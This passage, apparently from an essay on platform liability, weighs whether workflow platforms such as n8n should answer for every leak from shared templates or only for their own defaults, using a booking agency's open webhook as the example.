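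If platforms had to pay for every leak, they would have good reason to remove strangers' templates or allow only those from large companies. A small platform might not survive its first serious claim, though a rich one could absorb the cost. Platforms also can't tell whether an open webhook is a mistake, since a volunteer's harmless test and an agency's live workflow can use the same setting.

A narrower rule would make platforms liable for their own defaults, but not for everything in other people's templates. In the booking case, n8n would be partly liable if it had published the webhook without asking about a login. If n8n had required a login, and the agency had removed it after a clear warning that strangers could read customer records, only the agency would be liable. This rule would give n8n a reason to ask about a login when someone imports a workflow, as well as when someone creates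 one.
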